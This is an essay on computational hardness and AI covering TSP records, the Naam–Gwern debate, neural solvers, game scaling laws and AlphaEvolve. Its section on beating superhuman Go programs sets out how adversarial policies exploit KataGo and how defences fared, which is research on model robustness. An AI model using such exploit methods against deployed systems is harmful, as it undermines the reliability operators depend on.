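Proving that a tour is optimal can take far more computation than finding it. The University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation* describes a more recent example, a walking tour of 81,998 bars in South Korea. Helsgaun received the data in December 2024 and had a tour within 0.09% of the optimum an hour later. He found the optimal tour the next day, although nobody yet knew it was optimal. The whole project took three months and about 44 CPU-years, nearly all of it for the proof.

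That was still much less computing time than the 250 or so CPU-years needed for a tour of 49,687 British pubs, solved in 2018. For the Korean tour, the team spent longer looking for cuts and compared 16 ways to branch at each step. The search then needed 2,121 subproblems, compared with 557,271 for the pub tour. The team does not know whether the new strategy is that much better or they were lucky with this instance.

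Nobody has found a tour of 1,904,711 populated places around the world and proved it to be the shortest. According to the University of Waterloo's *World TSP*, Yuichi Nagata set the current record of 7,515,755,912 metres in October 2025, beating Helsgaun's 2021 tour by 44 metres. The best lower bound, computed with Concorde in June 2007, shows that Nagata's tour is at most 0.0471% longer than the shortest possible tour.

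Progress on this tour has slowed. The record fell by 1,338 km between September 2003 and November 2008, by 169 km in the next three years, and by only 22 km in the 14 years after that. The best tour is still 3,538 km longer than the lower bound. LKH had already found the optimum in both of the large instances above, so most of this gap probably comes from a weak bound rather than a poor tour.

The last fraction of a percent takes the most computation because the easy changes run out. In a poor tour, swapping two or three links often helps. In a very good one, any remaining improvement may require changing many links at once, and the number of combinations to try grows rapidly with the number of links. Proving that a tour is optimal also requires ruling out every shorter one. The University of Waterloo's *LAP7454* records that Helsgaun found the best tour of a 7,454-city instance in 2003,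 but the proof came only in 2017. Difficulty also depends on more than size. The University of Waterloo's *XIA16928* lists a 16,928-city instance as open, with a best known tour length of 52,850 and a lower bound of 52,838.

### The argument that complexity limits AI

If useful problems get harder much faster than they get bigger, extra intelligence might not achieve much. The writer Ramez Naam makes this argument in two blog posts, which Gwern Branwen quotes and disputes in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. Naam notes that a dollar buys trillions of times more computing power than it did when computational chemistry began in the 1950s, yet the field's problems are still hard. He thinks designing a more intelligent mind is probably similar.

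One of Naam's readers modelled this. A mind of intelligence 1 can design one of intelligence 2, and in one version the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of that mind's intelligence. If a mind of intelligence *k* can handle *k* times as much difficulty as a mind of intelligence 1, it can design one of intelligence 2√*k*. Successive generations then have intelligence 1, 2, 2.83, 3.36 and so on, approaching 4 but never passing it.

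Nathan Myhrvold, formerly Microsoft's chief technology officer, makes a looser version of the argument. He writes that theorists have proved that some mathematical problems will always be difficult or impossible for computers, and that people who can extend what computers can do will therefore always have work.

Keith Adams finds the same limits reassuring. In Pebblebed's *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, he argues that computational hardness has an exact meaning, whereas nobody can prove theorems about "intelligence". Hard problems could therefore confine an AI however intelligent it was, much as cryptography keeps out attackers. His first example is the travelling salesman problem.

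Gwern reconstructs the general argument in eight steps:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent has to solve are NP-hard or similarly difficult.
2. Agents can solve such tasks only when they are small.
3. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger ones than other agents can.
4. Solving a slightly larger task brings only a slightly greater reward.
5. A slightly greater reward has small long-term consequences.
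6. So an AI that becomes the best agent has only small long-term consequences.
7. If each AI has small consequences, all AIs together do too.
8. So the arrival of intelligent AI has only small consequences.

This opponent's summary overstates Adams's argument. Adams argues that hard problems limit what an AI can do, which does not imply that the AI's effects would be small.

### Gwern's reply

Gwern accepts that the conclusion follows but considers each of the first five premises questionable or false. The claim that most tasks are NP-hard treats a fact about worst cases as if it applied to ordinary ones. Few people need a method that solves every instance exactly, and there are several ways to manage without one:

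- *Typical cases.* The sorting method Quicksort has a worse worst case than merge sort, but is usually faster. Logistics companies likewise plan good routes all the time, although the worst cases are intractable.
- *Approximation.* Gwern cites a world tour within 0.0474% of the optimum and dates it to 2007. Waterloo's records show that the lower bound dates from 2007 but the tour that fits this figure dates from 2011.
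- *Specialisation.* Sorting *n* items by comparing them takes on the order of *n* log *n* steps. A program that only ever sorts numbers can often do it in about *n*.
- *Changing the problem.* A warehouse robot may see less well than a person, but the owner can put barcodes on the floor so that it always knows where it is.

The 85,900-city tour is also a good answer to the premise that agents can solve only small instances.

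Gwern disputes the premise that the best agent can solve only slightly larger problems, pointing out that complexity theory ignores constant factors. Better code, specialised chips and more hardware can make a program orders of magnitude faster, perhaps enough to handle problems twice or ten times the size. This reply is weaker than it looks, because even large speedups add few cities when running time grows exponentially. The Held–Karp algorithm, an exact method for the travelling salesman problem, takes about *n*²2ⁿ steps. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only 28 cities in the time the original computer needs for 20. Going from 20 cities to 40 would take four million times the computation. Constant factors help much more when the running time grows slowly, and the solvers that handle thousands of cities do so mainly by exploiting structure.

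The next premise is that slightly better solutions bring only slightly greater rewards. Gwern replies that competition can magnify small advantages. If a delivery company has revenue of 100 and costs of 97, cutting its costs by 1% raises its profit by about a third, from 3 to 3.97. Small advantages also accumulate over time, which counts against the premise about long-term consequences. In Gwern's example, a chess program that wins 94% of its games against a champion wins about 99.8% of five-game matches.

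Gwern also objects that Naam's model keeps the resources for each generation fixed, although an AI might obtain more hardware. An AI no better than people at hard problems could still change society, because it could run as a very large number of copies.

### Where each side is right

Gwern is right that NP-hardness has not prevented excellent solutions to the travelling salesman problem, but this success also leaves a more intelligent solver little to gain. Nobody can shorten the world tour by more than 0.0471%. A company that already plans its routes with a solver as good as LKH can't save 1% by finding shorter tours through the same stops. It would have to change something else, such as where its warehouses are.

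Some other NP-hard problems are harder to approximate. The maximum independent set problem is to find the largest group of nodes in a network with no link between any two of them. Martin Schuetz, Kyle Brubaker and Helmut Katzgraber note in *Combinatorial Optimization with Physics-Inspired Graph Neural Networks* (2021) that, in general, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a result within any constant factor of the optimum unless P = NP. P = NP would mean that every problem whose answers can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly, which most researchers doubt.

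Typical cases can be hard too. In a large random network where every node has *d* links, the largest independent set contains about 2 log(*d*)/*d* of the nodes when *d* is large. Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi (2022) point out in *Modern graph neural networks do worse than classical greedy algorithms* that no known algorithm does better than log(*d*)/*d*, half as many. Nobody chose these networks to be difficult, so Gwern's distinction between worst and typical cases doesn't help here.

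Adams's argument requires problems that are hard in nearly every case, because an AI could get around the limit by solving the easy ones. NP-hardness alone doesn't guarantee this, and the travelling salesman problem would be a poor barrier. Cryptographic problems are better suited, but nobody has proved that they are hard.

### Neural networks and language models against classical solvers

Schuetz and his co-authors also claimed that their graph neural network (a network that passes information along the links of a graph) matched or beat existing solvers on problems with up to millions of variables. Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi tested this claim by comparing the neural network with a simple greedy algorithm for finding independent sets. The algorithm picks the node with the fewest remaining neighbours, removes those neighbours and repeats. On random networks with five links per node, it found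 sets 6% larger than the neural network did. With a million nodes, it ran on a laptop and was over 10,000 times faster.

Schuetz, Brubaker and Katzgraber (2023) replied to their critics that greedy algorithms are expected to do well on networks with few links, so this one test was unrepresentative. They reported better scaling than the comparison had shown and pointed to promising results on graph colouring, particularly with denser networks. The reply is reasonable about other problems, but the original paper had itself used independent sets as evidence.

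More recent neural solvers come closer to the classical ones. Wizwand's *Traveling Salesperson Problem on TSPLIB rl1304*, a leaderboard with results from September 2025, covers one instance with 1,304 cities. Concorde found the optimal tour in 25.8 seconds. In about the same time, the neural method ViTSP found a tour 0.14% longer. LKH-3, the current version of Helsgaun's program, found a tour 0.55% longer than the optimum with its default settings, but reached the optimum with other settings. Wizwand's *Traveling Salesman Problem on TSP-10k* covers random instances with 10,000 cities. In February 2026, the best neural method there ran for longer than LKH-3 and produced tours 2.7% longer. Leaderboards are only a rough guide, because hardware and settings affect the results.

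Another approach uses language models to write the code for a heuristic. A program scores the code on sample instances, and the models try to improve on the best versions. The results vary widely. EoH, an early system, produced a tour 90% longer than the optimum on the 1,304-city instance. In Wizwand's *Traveling Salesman Problem on TSP 20 nodes (held-out instances)*, which uses only 20 cities, the heuristics produce tours from 0.01% to 11.8% longer than the optimum. Held–Karp would solve instances of that size exactly in about 400 million steps, which would take a few seconds.

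*Large Language Model-Driven Full-Component Evolution of Adaptive Large Neighborhood Search* (2026) reports a clearer success. Language models rewrote each component of a classical method that repeatedly removes part of a solution and rebuilds it. The evolved versions consistently beat a tuned classical version in the same running time, on the travelling salesman problem and on routing vehicles with limited capacity. But the classical version is a weaker baseline than LKH, and evolving even one component over 300 generations took hundreds of runs of the whole method. *Vehicle Routing Problem Meets Large Language Models* (2026) adds that how well such heuristics transfer to other problems depends on details like the scoring function.

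Learning may be more useful inside classical solvers than as a replacement for them. NeuroLKH, for example, trains a network to predict which links are promising and uses LKH for the search. *Graph Neural Network-based Algorithm Selection for the Traveling Salesman Problem* (2026) uses a network to choose which solver to run on a given instance, and still calls Concorde the gold standard among exact methods. *Self-Supervised Combinatorial Optimization with Constraints via Frank-Wolfe* (September 2026) uses Concorde and LKH-3 as baselines for its neural method. People have optimised this measurable task extremely well, but mostly with hand-designed algorithms and decades of mathematics.

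### Language models on paired easy and hard problems

A small change to a problem can make it NP-complete. A program can colour a network with two colours, so that linked nodes differ, by colouring one node, which determines the colours of its neighbours, their neighbours and so on. With three colours, each step leaves a choice, and no known method is fast on every network. *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (Sayeedi, Sayeedi et al., 2026) uses 12 pairs of problems like these to test whether language models detect the difference.

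The team had an AI system repeatedly rewrite each problem as an unfamiliar story, aiming to make four other models fail. Automatic checks were meant to keep the answer and the complexity class the same, but human reviewers still judged 4.2% of a sample of 480 rewrites unfaithful. The team removed those, but similar errors probably remain among the unreviewed statements. The final benchmark has 2,114 statements.

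Twelve models, from the small Gemma-3-4B to GPT-5.6 Sol, each wrote one Python program per statement, which had to pass every test. Averaged over the problem families, they solved 63.8% of the easy statements and 35.4% of the NP-complete ones. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, solving 94.4% of the easy statements and 68.4% of the NP-complete ones. Part of the difference between easy and NP-complete problems came from familiar wording, as the gap shrank from 24.6 points on the original statements to 14.5 on their final rewrites.

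The team also scored the programs for NP-complete problems under four time limits, which were given to the models in advance. Increasing the limit from 1 second to 10 raised the mean success rate only from 28.5% to 31.9%, and no model gained more than 5.1 percentage points. Sayeedi and colleagues conclude that most failures come from programs that are wrong or don't run, since extra time would have helped programs that were correct but slow.

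That inference is not secure on its own. If a program's running time doubles with each additional item, giving it ten times as long lets it handle only about three more items, so a correct program could still be far too slow. The breakdown of failed tests is better evidence. On the NP-complete problems, crashes caused 44.1% of failures, wrong answers 33.2% and timeouts only 22.7%. Many of the crashes came from malformed or truncated code, or from misreading the input format, errors that have little to do with computational complexity. Timeouts mattered more in the two hardest families, where they caused about 46% of the failures. Even there, the team's reference programs could solve the test cases, so the models failed on instances that a known algorithm can handle.

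## Board games and the returns to more computation

Board games fit Wei's claim well because their rules determine the winner exactly and instantly. In board games, the three meanings of "optimised" are also distinct: beating people, improving with more computation, and playing perfectly.

In checkers (draughts), a program beat the best people long before anyone knew what perfect play was. IEEE Spectrum's *Checkers Solved* (2007) recounts that the human champion Marion Tinsley defeated Jonathan Schaeffer's program Chinook in 1992 but had to withdraw from a rematch in 1994. Chinook won the world championship that year. According to Science News, it used rules of thumb to guess the best move. Schaeffer's team did not prove until 2007 that the game is a draw if neither side makes a mistake.

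### How AlphaZero learns

A game program looks ahead through possible moves and replies, then evaluates the positions it reaches. With ten moves available each turn, it evaluates 10,000 positions to look four turns ahead and a million to look six turns ahead.

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, keeps its search small by learning which moves to examine. Its neural network takes a position and returns a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Monte Carlo tree search uses these outputs to build a tree of future positions, adding one at a time. Each walk through the tree starts at the current position and favours moves that look good or have rarely been tried, until it reaches a new position. The search uses the network's estimate for that position to update the average estimate for every move along the path. After a fixed number of these walks, called visits, the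 program plays the move it has explored most.

The program trains by playing against itself. The search usually picks better moves than the network would alone, so the network learns to predict the search's moves, along with the winner of each game. A better network makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats. The rules score every game exactly and the method needs no human games, so only computation limits the supply of data.

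The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) calls it surprising that one architecture, AlphaZero, mastered chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. Nobody had found good rules of thumb for judging Go positions. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero was stronger at chess than the conventional engine Stockfish, although it examined about 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish examined 70 million. The two approaches have since merged, and the Stockfish project now trains its own networks on over 100 billion positions of evaluation data from Lc0, an open-source program of the AlphaZero type.

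### Elo ratings and logarithmic returns

The usual measure of playing strength is the Elo rating. If one player's rating is *D* points above another's, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a win, is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}$$

A lead of 200 points gives 76%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%.

Returns to computation are logarithmic if every tenfold increase adds the same number of rating points. Suppose a program starts at a rating of 2,000 and gains 250 points with each tenfold increase. It reaches 2,250 with 10 times the computation, 2,500 with 100 times and 2,750 with 1,000 times. If the original program uses one unit of computation, the first 250 points take 9 extra units and the third 250 take 900. At these three higher ratings, the program would score 81%, 95% and 98.7% against its original version.

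The same returns look different on another scale. If a tenfold increase adds *g* points, then a player with computation *C*₁ facing one with *C*₂ has odds of winning (ignoring draws) of

$$\frac{P}{1-P} = \left(\frac{C_1}{C_2}\right)^{g/400}$$

So the rating rises in equal steps, the expected score flattens out below 100%, and the odds grow as a power of computation.

### Jones's experiment with Hex

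*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured these returns in Hex, a game in which players take turns placing pieces on a rhombus-shaped board and the first to connect their own two sides wins. The rules are simple and work on a board of any size.

Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, with networks ranging from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. He saved 2,800 snapshots during training and calculated Elo ratings from matches between them. The program MoHex plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, so he could set perfect play at an Elo of zero and measure how far below it each snapshot fell.

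On every board size, the best rating for a given amount of training followed the same curve. It stayed flat near random play, rose by about 500 Elo points per tenfold increase in computation, and levelled off at perfect play. On the rising part of the curve, a player with twice its opponent's computation should win about 70% of the time by the Elo formula, while Jones gives the figure as roughly two thirds.

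Jones points out that a trivial game gives almost the same result. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of computation, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws as its opponent wins exactly two thirds of the time. The odds of winning always equal the ratio of computation, so a tenfold increase adds 400 Elo points. Skill at Hex might therefore amount to picking the best from a pool of strategies that grows with computation, though Jones acknowledges that the resemblance may be a coincidence.

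The curves had no sudden jumps, and those from small boards predicted those from larger ones. Each extra row and column multiplied the computation needed for perfect play by seven. On the 9×9 board, training to perfect play took just under three hours on one graphics card. If the pattern continued to 19×19, the size of a Go board, training would take 7¹⁰ times as long, or nearly 100,000 years on the same card.

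Jones also found that, on the 9×9 board, a program given ten times as much training could reach the same strength with about a fifteenth of the computation per move, until the search shrank to a single position. At that rate, the extra training reduces total computation if the original program would use more than about 9.6 times as much computation for playing as for training.

In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) found similar scaling in Connect Four and Pentago. They also found that a fixed amount of computation is best used to train a larger network and stop long before it has finished improving. If the same law holds for chess and Go, AlphaZero's designers could have produced a better player with the same computation by using a network up to 100 times larger. A flat training curve can therefore mean that the network has reached its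 limit, even though better play is still possible.

### Five fields over several decades

In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) looked for the same pattern in historical records, comparing performance with computing power in chess, Go and three economically important fields.

| Field | Gain per tenfold increase in computation | Data points | Variation explained |
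|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 31 | 88% |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 104 | 49% |
| Temperature forecasts, 3 days ahead | 0.33°F less error | 22 | 94% |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points out of 100 | 5 | 87% |
| Oil exploration at BP | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 33 | 85% |

Thompson and his co-authors conclude that steady improvement needs exponentially growing computation. In weather forecasting, the average error three days ahead fell from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017. On the fitted line, getting from 3°F to 2°F would take another thousandfold increase in computation. They warn that progress in many fields will slow if computing power stops getting cheaper.

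The evidence is uneven. The protein folding result rests on only five data points. The oil result comes from one company, because the team rejected data from three others as too sparse or unreliable. It also adjusts for a decline of 14 percentage points a year in the success rate at a given level of computing, as companies use up the easier sites. The oil trend cannot continue far, since a company that starts with a 30% success rate would pass 100% before its second tenfold increase in computing.

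Hardware and software improved over the same decades, so their effects are also hard to separate. The chess regression leaves only 12% of the variation for everything except computing power. Yet Thompson and colleagues cite a finding that a modern chess program could have played at world champion Garry Kasparov's level on a 1994 desktop computer, several years before the supercomputer Deep Blue did. That suggests software contributed much more than 12%. The team bases its argument for causation on engineering tests, such as running the same weather model for longer, which show that computation helps but not how much of the improvement came from hardware and how much from software.

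This result also depends on the choice of scale. An Elo rating is a logarithm, as *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) points out, so the straight line in Elo that Thompson and colleagues contrast with the power laws economists usually assume is itself a power law in playing strength. At 242 points per tenfold increase, a chess program's odds against a fixed opponent grow as computation to the power 0.6. Doubling the computation gives an expected score of 60% against the original program, and an expected score of 99% takes about 2,000 times the original computation. The forecasting result does not depend on the scale in this way, because degrees are not logarithmic.

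### What perfect play took

Solutions to games come in several strengths. An ultra-weak solution gives only the result of perfect play from the starting position. A weak solution also gives a strategy that achieves this result with reasonable computing power. A strong solution gives the result from every position that can arise.

A weak solution takes much less computation than checking every game, because the proof has to cover all of the opponent's moves but only one good reply to each. If each player has *b* moves per turn and the game lasts *d* turns, the proof covers about *b*^(*d*/2) games instead of *b*^*d*. Proving a draw requires doing this once for each side. Othello has about ten moves per turn and lasts about 58 turns, so the number of games falls from about 10⁵⁸ to about 2 × 10²⁹. Many of those games pass through the same positions, which reduces the computation further.

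To solve checkers, Schaeffer's team built a database of 39 trillion endgame positions with their exact results, then searched forward from the start of the game until they reached it. Once ten pieces are left, the program cannot lose, according to Live Science's *Computer Program Can't Lose at Checkers*. Scientific American's *Computers Solve Checkers* reports that the work ran on dozens of computers for 18 years. *Checkers is solved* (2007) gives the number of possible positions as 5 × 10²⁰, but the proof took only 10¹⁴ calculations, according to History of Information.

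Takizawa (2023) claims in *Othello is Solved* to have weakly solved a much larger game, with about 10²⁸ positions. He first listed the 2,958,551 distinct positions with 50 empty squares and had an existing program, Edax, estimate the result of each. He then chose 2,587 whose estimates, if correct, would together prove that Othello is a draw. Checking them meant solving about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares. Whenever one of these results contradicted an estimate, his algorithm worked out which further positions to solve, and all 2,587 of the original estimates held.

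The search covered 1.5 × 10¹⁸ positions, or about one in every 6.5 billion. At the speed Takizawa reports, this would take about 1,300 years on a single 3 GHz processor core, half the work of factoring RSA-250. He acknowledges that his result barely qualifies as a weak solution, because his program still needs a lot of computation to play some positions. He has published the code and data. *Strongly Solving 2048 4x3* (2025) lists Othello beside checkers as weakly solved, which suggests that other researchers accept the claim, but not that they have checked it.

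Takizawa's program plays perfectly in the sense that it never loses, but it isn't guaranteed to take advantage of an opponent's blunders, so it may not win as often as possible. A strong solution would fix this, but Takizawa considers one intractable for Othello. *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 Connect-Four on Consumer Grade Hardware* (Böck, 2025) presents one for Connect Four, a far smaller game. *Semi-Strongly solved* (2024) gives an intermediate solution for 6×6 Othello, covering every position reachable while at least one player makes no mistakes.

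### Why chess and Go remain unsolved

Chess has about 10⁴⁷ positions (*Learning to Play*), and Go has about 10¹⁷² (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*). When checkers and Othello were solved, the exponent of the number of positions searched was about two thirds of the exponent of the total number of positions. If the same pattern held for chess and Go, solving chess would require searching about 10³¹ positions, and solving Go about 10¹¹⁵. Even at one operation per position, the chess search would take 20,000 times the computation used to train Grok 4.

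Two games are weak evidence for a pattern, and the size of a game's search space is only a rough guide to how much computation it takes to solve. *Gardner's Minichess Variant is solved* (2013) proves that chess on a 5×5 board is a draw. Its search space is about as large as that of checkers, but most of the work ran on laptops and a person can check the whole proof. Takizawa suggests that chess might be the next major game to be solved, but he thinks it may take theoretical breakthroughs as well as faster computers.

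Chess has not been solved, so nobody can measure how far the best programs are from perfect play. Draws make this harder, and most experts believe that perfect play leads to a draw, although nobody has proved it. Suppose a perfect player would beat a certain engine in 2% of games and draw the rest. The perfect player would score 51%, a lead of only 7 Elo points. An engine that lost twice as often would be only 14 points behind. Near perfection, halving an engine's losses barely changes its rating, so a tenfold increase in computation could not add another 242 points.

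Testers can make differences between engines easier to see by starting games from openings that favour one side and having each engine play both sides. Stockfish 19's developers report that it gained up to 44 Elo points over version 18 and won more than three times as many pairs of games as it lost. Such a test shows which engine is better, but the size of the gap depends partly on the openings. Unlike Jones's comparison with MoHex, it cannot show how much room for improvement remains.

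### Beating a superhuman Go program

Go programs turned out to have a different kind of room for improvement. Wang and colleagues trained a program to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. This attacker could query KataGo's network but not see its weights. It started from random play and trained in much the same way as AlphaZero, with two main changes. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, instead of assuming that its opponent would choose moves the way it did. As it improved, it faced stronger versions of KataGo.

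The first attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo when KataGo played without search. Training the attacker took 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo. It won by luring KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer scoring rules. This was close to a technicality, so the team barred KataGo from passing early and trained a new attacker.

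The second attacker found a real weakness. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it completely. The attacker gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring, and KataGo does not respond until it is too late. The attacker won 97.3% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting well above the best human level, or 95.7% with the ban on early passing, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*. At ten million visits, the attacker still won 72%. Human experts can learn this method and use it without a computer.

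The attacker beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but is otherwise a poor player and loses to amateurs. No set of Elo ratings can describe this, because the formula always makes the higher-rated player the favourite. KataGo's rating accurately summarises its games against ordinary opponents, but no one could have predicted these results from it.

Self-play explains part of the weakness. It supplies unlimited data with exact scores, but only from positions the program tends to reach, and these rings rarely appear in them. If a ring appeared in one of every 100,000 self-play games and KataGo lost each time, its average score would fall by at most a thousandth of a percentage point, so training would do little to correct the mistake. But an opponent who can produce a ring in every game would almost always win, so a high average score does not limit how badly a program can do in the worst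 case.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. KataGo's developer had already begun to start a small share of its training games from ring positions. The team also ran nine rounds of training in which attacker and defender took turns to improve. Finally, they built a new Go program around a vision transformer, a different type of network, in case the original type was the cause. They then trained new attackers against each defence:

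| Defended program | Attack | Visits per move by the defender | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Two-stone "gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, final attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, new attacker | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, new attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
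| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the newly discovered gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and cannot recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. Finding the attack took 6% as much computation as training the network it beat. The two defences that trained on attacks reliably stopped those attacks, and new attacks often failed against deeper search. *Beyond the Board* reports that the 65% win rate against the December 2023 network fell to 27% at 65,536 visits. But the defender kept failing against variations on the ring that people find easy to handle.

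Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. The main obstacle is finding the attacks, which took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. KataGo's training project announced a "very strong" new network in April 2026, but strength in ordinary games does not show whether a network would resist a newly trained attacker. Takizawa's Othello program may only draw against a weak opponent, but if his proof is correct, no attacker can beat it.

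## Mathematical constructions found by AI search

Many open problems in mathematics ask for the best object of some kind, such as the tightest packing or the largest set of grid points that avoids some pattern. A program can score an attempt exactly and quickly, but usually nobody knows the best possible score. Packing the 11 hexagons in Wei's post into the smallest possible outer hexagon is a typical case. Kravatskiy, Khrulkov and Oseledets report in *ImprovEvolve* (2026) that the smallest outer hexagon people had found has a side of 3.9434. AlphaEvolve reduced this to 3.9301 in 2025, and the three researchers' own program has since reached 3.9245. Comparing areas shows only that the side must be at least 3.32, so it is unclear how much further it can shrink.

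### How FunSearch and AlphaEvolve work

A local search like those for the travelling salesman problem would make small changes to the packing itself. FunSearch, the forerunner of AlphaEvolve, instead changes short Python programs that build the object. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, describe the cycle that both systems use:

1. The user supplies an evaluator and a few simple programs.
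2. The system picks some of the higher-scoring programs and shows them to a language model, along with any advice from the user.
3. The model writes altered versions.
4. The evaluator runs each new program and scores what it builds.
5. The best new programs join the pool, and the cycle repeats from step 2.

Calling a language model takes far more computation than moving a hexagon slightly, so this search can test far fewer candidates. Georgiev and colleagues suggest that it can still succeed because elegant mathematical objects often have short descriptions as code, while most of the mediocre objects that trap a local search do not. Levin's universal search also favours short programs, and a language model adds a bias towards the kinds of program that people write.

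FunSearch changes a single function of 10 to 20 lines and typically uses millions of samples from a small language model. It found new solutions to the cap set problem, in which the goal is to choose as many points as possible with no three in a line. *The Little Scientist* (Smith, 2026) puts the cost of one FunSearch result at $800 to $1,400, for two million programs. AlphaEvolve rewrites whole files of up to several hundred lines and benefits from stronger models, so it needs only thousands of samples. It can also spend hours evaluating a program on many processors, while FunSearch needed each evaluation to finish within about 20 minutes on one processor.

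If the evaluator is very fast, a conventional search can score millions of candidates in the time it takes to call the model once. AlphaEvolve's *search mode* therefore has the model write search programs, so that one call can produce a search that tests millions of candidates. Each program in the pool is a heuristic that receives the best construction so far and tries to improve it within a fixed time, for example 100 seconds. The program's score is that of the best construction it finds.

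The heuristics that work best change during a run. Early ones tend to make broad changes, and later ones make fine adjustments suited to the problem. A record may therefore come from a chain of specialised programs that are hard to interpret, but anyone can still check the final construction.

### Multiplying 4×4 matrices

One of AlphaEvolve's best-known results is a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The usual method takes 64, four for each of the 16 entries in the answer. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8. Treating a 4×4 matrix as four 2×2 blocks and applying his method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49. Smith describes AlphaEvolve's method as the first improvement on Strassen's for this case in 56 years.

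A method of this kind is a list of *R* products. Write the 16 entries of the first matrix as *a*₁ to *a*₁₆, those of the second as *b*₁ to *b*₁₆, and those of the answer as *c*₁ to *c*₁₆. Then

$$m_r = \Big(\sum_i u_{ri}\,a_i\Big)\Big(\sum_j v_{rj}\,b_j\Big), \qquad c_k = \sum_{r=1}^{R} w_{rk}\,m_r$$

Each product *m_r* multiplies one weighted sum by another, and each entry of the answer is a weighted sum of the products. Only the multiplications in *m_r* count, because the weights are fixed in advance. With *R* = 48, a candidate is a list of 48 × 48 = 2,304 weights. To check it, a program multiplies out the brackets and compares 16³ = 4,096 coefficients with the correct ones. A search can improve a candidate that is nearly right, but the method is valid only if every coefficient matches exactly.

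The same method works on larger matrices if they are divided into blocks, and those blocks into smaller blocks. For two 1,024×1,024 matrices this takes five levels, and using 48 multiplications instead of 49 at each level saves about 10% of the total. Extra additions may cancel the gain. A complex multiplication takes at least three real ones, so this method saves nothing on matrices of real numbers. Nobody knows the smallest possible number of multiplications.

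### The 67-problem study

Georgiev and colleagues, who include the mathematician Terence Tao, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems in analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. It rediscovered the best-known result in most cases, improved on it in several, and fell short in others. They also published the failures, including those on problems they had tried only briefly. They think experts using traditional methods could have matched some of the improvements, but AlphaEvolve made it practical to work on many problems because preparing each one usually took no more than a few hours.

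The team measured costs on an inequality that can be stated in terms of probability. If two independent random numbers come from the same distribution on an interval of length ½, their sum lies in an interval of length 1. The aim is to choose the distribution that makes the peak of the sum's probability density as low as possible. A uniform distribution gives a peak of 2. A simple formula lowers it to π/2, or about 1.571, which mathematicians once conjectured was the best possible. The record before AlphaEvolve was about 1.510, and AlphaEvolve reached 1.503. The best proof shows only that the peak cannot go below 1.28, so it is unknown how much further it can be lowered, if at all.

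Runs with 20 parallel threads beat the old record much sooner than runs with 2, but they used more calls to the language model in total. The threads share their best constructions, but each makes its own calls to the model for suggestions. The measurements were noisy, with 100 runs using 2 threads and only 10 runs using 20 threads.

A cheap language model was the most economical choice on this problem. It needed about twice as many calls as a model that cost 15 times as much per input token and 30 times as much per output token, so its total cost was roughly a tenth as much. It beat the published record for a few dollars. It could not find the most elaborate constructions for Nikodym sets, a harder problem. Using only the strongest model did not always give the best results, possibly because weaker models add variety.

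#### The Nikodym experiment

A Nikodym set is a set of points in a finite plane that has *q*² points, with *q* points on each line. Every point of the plane must lie on a line whose other points all belong to the set. The aim is to make the set as small as possible.

When *q* is the square of a prime, mathematicians already know how to leave out about *q*^(3/2) points. Without a hint, AlphaEvolve left out only on the order of *q* log *q* points. The team then reran the experiment with the hint that a set of size *q*² − *q*^(3/2), plus a smaller term, was possible. AlphaEvolve immediately left out a constant fraction of *q*^(3/2) points and eventually found several constructions that matched the known result. For *q* = 101² = 10,201, ignoring constants, *q* log *q* is about 94,000 points and *q*^(3/2) is about a million.

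The hint may have suggested a method, though it did not describe one. The square root of *q* is a whole number only when *q* is a perfect square, so the exponent points towards constructions that use this fact. In Achille and Soatto's terms, the hint supplied a few relevant bits. But the people who gave it already knew the answer. On an open problem, a user can only guess that something better exists, as a researcher did when urging Anthropic's model to keep looking for an attack on AES.

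#### From examples to formulas

AlphaEvolve can also look for a single program that works at every size, by scoring each program on many sizes at once. The team used this *generalizer mode* on Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction. In three dimensions, with *p*³ points, it found a set of at most

$$\frac{1}{4}p^3 + \frac{7}{8}p^2 - \frac{1}{8}$$

points for any prime *p* that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4. For *p* = 5 that is 53 of the 125 points. The earlier record had the same first two terms, so the improvement is only in the remainder.

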